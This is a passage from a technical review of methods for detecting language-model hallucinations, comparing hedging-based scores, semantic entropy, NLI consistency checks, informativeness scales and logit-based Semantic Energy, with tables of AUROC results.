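*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses both rules. The judge prompts in *MetaFaith* (2025) and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also assign avoidance the maximum score, even though they define 0.0 as hesitant or non-committal language. But Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) score avoidance 0.0 in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*.

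A default decisiveness of 0.0 suits a detector better because it separates a shared refusal from a shared firm answer. It would not suit the faithfulness formula, which would give a consistent, honest refusal a faithfulness of 0 because its confidence would be 1 and its decisiveness 0. Under the 0.0 rule, an answer such as "it depends on several factors" could score at either extreme, depending on whether the judge classifies it as avoidance or as a firm claim.

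Models' hedges were a poor guide to their confidence. Yona and colleagues averaged faithfulness with equal weight for each level of confidence, so a model that always answers firmly scores 0.5. With a plain prompt, five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two question sets. Prompts that asked for hedging raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.60.

### Wording combined with semantic entropy

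Ji and colleagues tested whether scoring the wording of answers improves hallucination detection. They tell the model to hedge if it is uncertain and collect several answers to each question. They define an answer's verbal uncertainty as 1 minus its decisiveness and average this over the answers. A logistic regression uses the average and the semantic entropy to predict whether the model's main answer is a hallucination.

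In one of their examples, they asked a model which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, and all ten samples said in different words that it had no information or didn't know the reference. The classifier put them in one cluster, so semantic entropy was 0, the same as for a well-known fact. The second score could help here because the judge gives avoidance 0.0 by default, which distinguishes these answers from a well-known fact.

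The table gives the AUROC for each score alone and for the two combined, along with how often each model refused to answer.

| Questions | Model | Refusals | Semantic entropy | Verbal uncertainty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5% | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
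| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| NQ-Open | Mistral-7B | 6.1% | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| NQ-Open | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.8% | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 15.4% | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.1% | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

The combination beat semantic entropy in all nine cases, by 0.005 to 0.22. For each model, the largest gain came on PopQA, where refusals were most common. Ji and colleagues label refusals as non-hallucinations, and their judge gives them the highest verbal uncertainty, so much of the gain could come from recognising refusals. They also note that few answers expressed doubt without refusing. The results are therefore good evidence that a wording score helps with refusals, but weak evidence about whether it helps with hedged claims.

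The combination would fail to flag a firm generic answer, since both its semantic entropy and its verbal uncertainty would be close to 0. When only one of several replies is generic, it can instead raise the semantic entropy. Asked when McDonald's sold a million burgers, a model gave three replies with dates, several that avoided the question, and one that began "McDonald's is a fast-food chain that has been selling burgers for many" and was cut off at the length limit. The generic reply formed its own cluster, which raised the entropy. Ji and colleagues marked it as a hallucination, though it contains no false statement.

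When semantic entropy was higher than verbal uncertainty, they also added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which made its wording more tentative. For Llama-3.1-8B, this cut confident hallucinations from an average of 32.4% of answers to 22.3%, but raised refusals from 19.1% to 27.9%. After this intervention, the wording partly reflects semantic entropy, so measuring verbal uncertainty separately would add less information.

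### Unprompted hedges as a warning of error

A detector could also treat hedging itself as a warning sign. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how well this works when nobody asks the model to hedge. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with the subject removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Raters coded the wording of each answer as hedged, qualified or assertive.

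Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Hedging still predicted errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56, because only about one answer in six contained a hedge. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a detector that flagged every hedged answer would miss about three-quarters of the errors.

The two hedging rates can be used to check the AUROC. A detector with only two possible scores has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, which gives 0.57 here. The three-level code did no better because raters seldom used "assertive".

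The code also put weak hedges such as "likely" in the same category as plain statements, so a finer scale might do somewhat better. Half the questions lacked their subject, which is unusual for a factual benchmark, but wrong answers to those questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to the full ones. Sadi and colleagues had also planned to ask questions repeatedly and measure consistency, but they did not run that part, so their results don't show whether hedging adds any information beyond agreement between samples.

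A hedge's meaning also changes with the task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They used contradictions among further samples to measure a model's confidence in each sentence, then averaged the confidence for sentences containing the same hedge. This average predicted confidence on new questions from the same dataset with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29.

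Even the order of the hedges changed between datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.86 when unhedged sentences were included as a category, but only 0.39 without them. The model distinguished hedged from unhedged sentences fairly consistently, but was much less consistent in how it ranked the hedges. A detector that converts hedging phrases into probabilities would probably need new settings for each kind of question.

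### Asking again in certain or uncertain wording

Instead of waiting for a model to hedge, a detector can write the hedge itself and see whether the answer changes. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* describes a method with three steps:

1. The model answers the question normally.
2. It answers again, but the prompt supplies the opening words of the answer, either "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be".
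3. An NLI classifier compares the two answers, each with the question attached. The suspicion score is the contradiction logit minus the entailment logit.

The score leaves out the neutral logit, as SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant does. With a single sample, the SelfCheckGPT score rises and falls with the same difference between the entailment and contradiction logits, so the new method is close to SelfCheckGPT with one specially prompted sample.

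The researchers tested it on text-davinci-003, an older GPT-3 model, using 5,949 questions from HotpotQA and 3,610 from NQ-Open. The table shows the AUROC for each method.

| Method | HotpotQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Second answer begins "It must be" | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| Second answer begins "I am not sure but it could be" | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI variant, 8 samples | 0.730 | 0.681 |
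| Probability of the first answer | 0.739 | 0.680 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.665 | 0.638 |

One extra answer did about as well as eight ordinary samples on HotpotQA and better than them on NQ-Open. But the opening that expressed certainty worked roughly as well as the one that expressed doubt, so the benefit probably comes from changing the prompt rather than from the expression of doubt.

In a smaller set of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, 87.5% of correct answers and 45.2% of wrong ones stayed the same after the uncertain opening. With "It must be", the figures were 82.8% and 32.9%. About a third or more of the errors were therefore consistent enough to go undetected, a weakness that ordinary sampling shares.

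The paper prints a few pairs with their scores, including some of the rare published examples of an NLI classifier comparing a firm answer with a hedged one. "1839" followed by "I am not sure but it could be 1845" scored 7.64, a strong contradiction despite the hedge. "Rachel, NV" followed by "I am not sure but it could be Las Vegas, Nevada" scored −6.70, as if the two places were the same. "Rachel, NV" happened to be correct, so this mistake improved the detector's result. In every pair, only the second answer has the added opening, so the examples don't show how the classifier would treat two hedged guesses.

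The uncertain opening could help with generic answers because it prompts the model to name a candidate. But if the first answer were "in the twentieth century" and the second "I am not sure but it could be 1958", the correct label would be neutral, and the score could be high or low. The experiments didn't include such a case.

### Measuring how specific an answer is

None of the wording scores measures informativeness, which requires a scale from precise to coarse answers. Yona and colleagues built such scales for the 12,452 factual questions in GRANOLA QA. They gave a language model each original answer with short WikiData descriptions and had it write progressively coarser versions. Each question has about three accepted answers on average.

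An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness is

exp(−λ × (i − 1))

where i is the most precise level it matches and λ sets how quickly credit falls. An answer that matches no level gets 0. If λ is 0.5 and the levels for Mark Bils are "December 1, 1958", "December 1958" and "1958", those answers get 1, 0.61 and 0.37. "In the twentieth century" gets 0 unless someone has added a fourth level for it.

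The scale needs a known correct answer, so it can't serve as a detector for new questions. It could make tests of detectors fairer, though, because a benchmark could report coarse but correct answers separately instead of labeling them simply "right" or "wrong".

Yona and colleagues' check for trivial answers, which blanks out the name in the question, might be easier to turn into a detector. They applied it by hand, and only to the reference answers. A detector could sample answers to "When was this person born?" and test whether they already support the answer given for Mark Bils. "In the twentieth century" might well fail this test, while an exact date would pass. CORE uses a fixed list of obvious statements for a similar purpose.

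Their decoding method, DRAG, also uses disagreement to choose a level of detail. It samples several answers and has a language model state what they have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. For example, three conflicting dates in 1958 become "1958". DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average when an answer at any accepted level of detail counted as correct. An agreement-based detector would correctly rate "1958" as reliable, but its score wouldn't show how much detail had been lost.

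### Training models to be informative

Another approach is to train models to give fewer generic answers. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) trained models on 3,000 questions with answers graded from specific to generic, a third of them from GRANOLA QA. A correct answer at level j earns a reward of 1/√j, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1.

For Mark Bils, the exact date would score 1 and the year alone 0.58. A wrong date would score −1, so if a model is sure of the year and has probability p of guessing the date correctly, guessing has an expected reward of 2p − 1. This is higher than 0.58 only if p is above 0.79. The reward therefore favours the most precise answer that the model can give reliably, which is a better target than agreement alone.

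Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned each model to give a more precise answer when its original answer was correct but coarse, and to say "I don't know" when that answer was wrong. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GRANOLA QA.

| Version | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | 53.4% |
| Prompted to be informative | 71.2% | 56.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the most precise answers | 71.5% | 58.0% |
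| InFact | 74.8% | 64.2% |

Simple prompting achieved most of the accuracy gain, but InFact increased informativeness clearly more than either alternative. Accuracy and informativeness also rose together for the other four models.

The reward depends on the quality of the graded answers. Yona and colleagues checked a sample of GRANOLA QA by hand and found trivial answers in about 6% of cases. For a question about which music label represents Sarah Buxton, the second accepted answer is "a music label". Under InFact's formula, that reply would earn 0.71, while an honest "I don't know" would earn nothing. Cohen and colleagues suspect that their models learned to write longer answers because length correlated with informativeness in training. They did not measure how training affected agreement between samples.

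Counting facts is a simpler way to measure informativeness, but it is easier to exploit. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B to meet a requested level of accuracy by removing the facts it was least confident in. When they asked for biographies with no errors, the share that had none rose from 0% with prompting to 23.6% with training. They measured informativeness as the number of separate facts, so "Song Kang has a name" would count as much as an exact birthday.

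### Scores that don't need disagreement

When all the samples agree, any further evidence has to come from something other than comparing them. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) use the logits that a model computes for each possible next token. They argue that logits contain information about how familiar the material is, and that some of this information is lost when the model converts them into probabilities. For example, three tokens with logits of 12, 11 and 10 have the same probabilities as three with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

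The method samples several answers and clusters them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The energy of a cluster is

−(1/n) × the sum, over its answers, of each answer's average logit

where n is the total number of samples and the average covers only the tokens that the model actually wrote. Lower energy means less suspicion. Energy can vary from question to question even when all the answers form one cluster.

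Ma and colleagues tested two models on English trivia questions and on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table covers only questions where all the samples fell into one cluster.

| Model | Questions | Wrong answers | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.500 | 0.621 |
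| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.500 | 0.658 |

The average gain was about 0.13, but semantic entropy is a weak baseline here because it gives every question the same score. Liu's token entropy had also reached about 0.60 on single-cluster questions from TruthfulQA, without using raw logits. Ma and colleagues didn't compare their method with token entropy on these questions, so the benefit of logits over ordinary probabilities is unclear. Across all questions, the gain over semantic entropy was between 0.028 and 0.059.

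They acknowledge that logits are not strictly a measure of energy. Adding 10 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so training doesn't directly determine their overall level. The method also requires access to logits, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Generic answers and token-level confidence

Semantic Energy still gives an answer a better score when more samples agree with it. Suppose six of ten answers are "in the twentieth century", the other four each give a different date, and every answer has an average logit of 15. The generic cluster has an energy of −9 and each date has −1.5, so the generic answer is scored as much more reliable.

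Low token uncertainty could mislead a detector even without this effect, because generic phrases use mostly common, predictable words. After "it depends on several", a model might assign the next word a probability near 1 even if it has no relevant information.

The experiments with changed prompts offer some indirect evidence. The opening "It must be" sometimes led GPT-3 to write that it was impossible to answer without more information. On HotpotQA, the average log probability per token was 0.18 higher for these replies than for the model's original answers, although it fell across all replies with that opening. A token-based detector would therefore tend to rate the non-answer as more confident than the original answer. Stock phrases may explain part of the increase, since a long run of predictable words raises the average.

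Token confidence can also be misleading on specific answers. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, note that token confidence could in principle catch errors that a model repeats in every sample. On their synthetic arithmetic questions, however, it performed worse than chance in four separate measurements, so wrong answers tended to have higher token confidence than right ones.

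A direct test would be to ask a model for both a generic and a specific answer to the same question, then compare their token scores. If the generic answer usually looked more certain, a low score would be weak evidence of whether the model knew the detail the user asked for.
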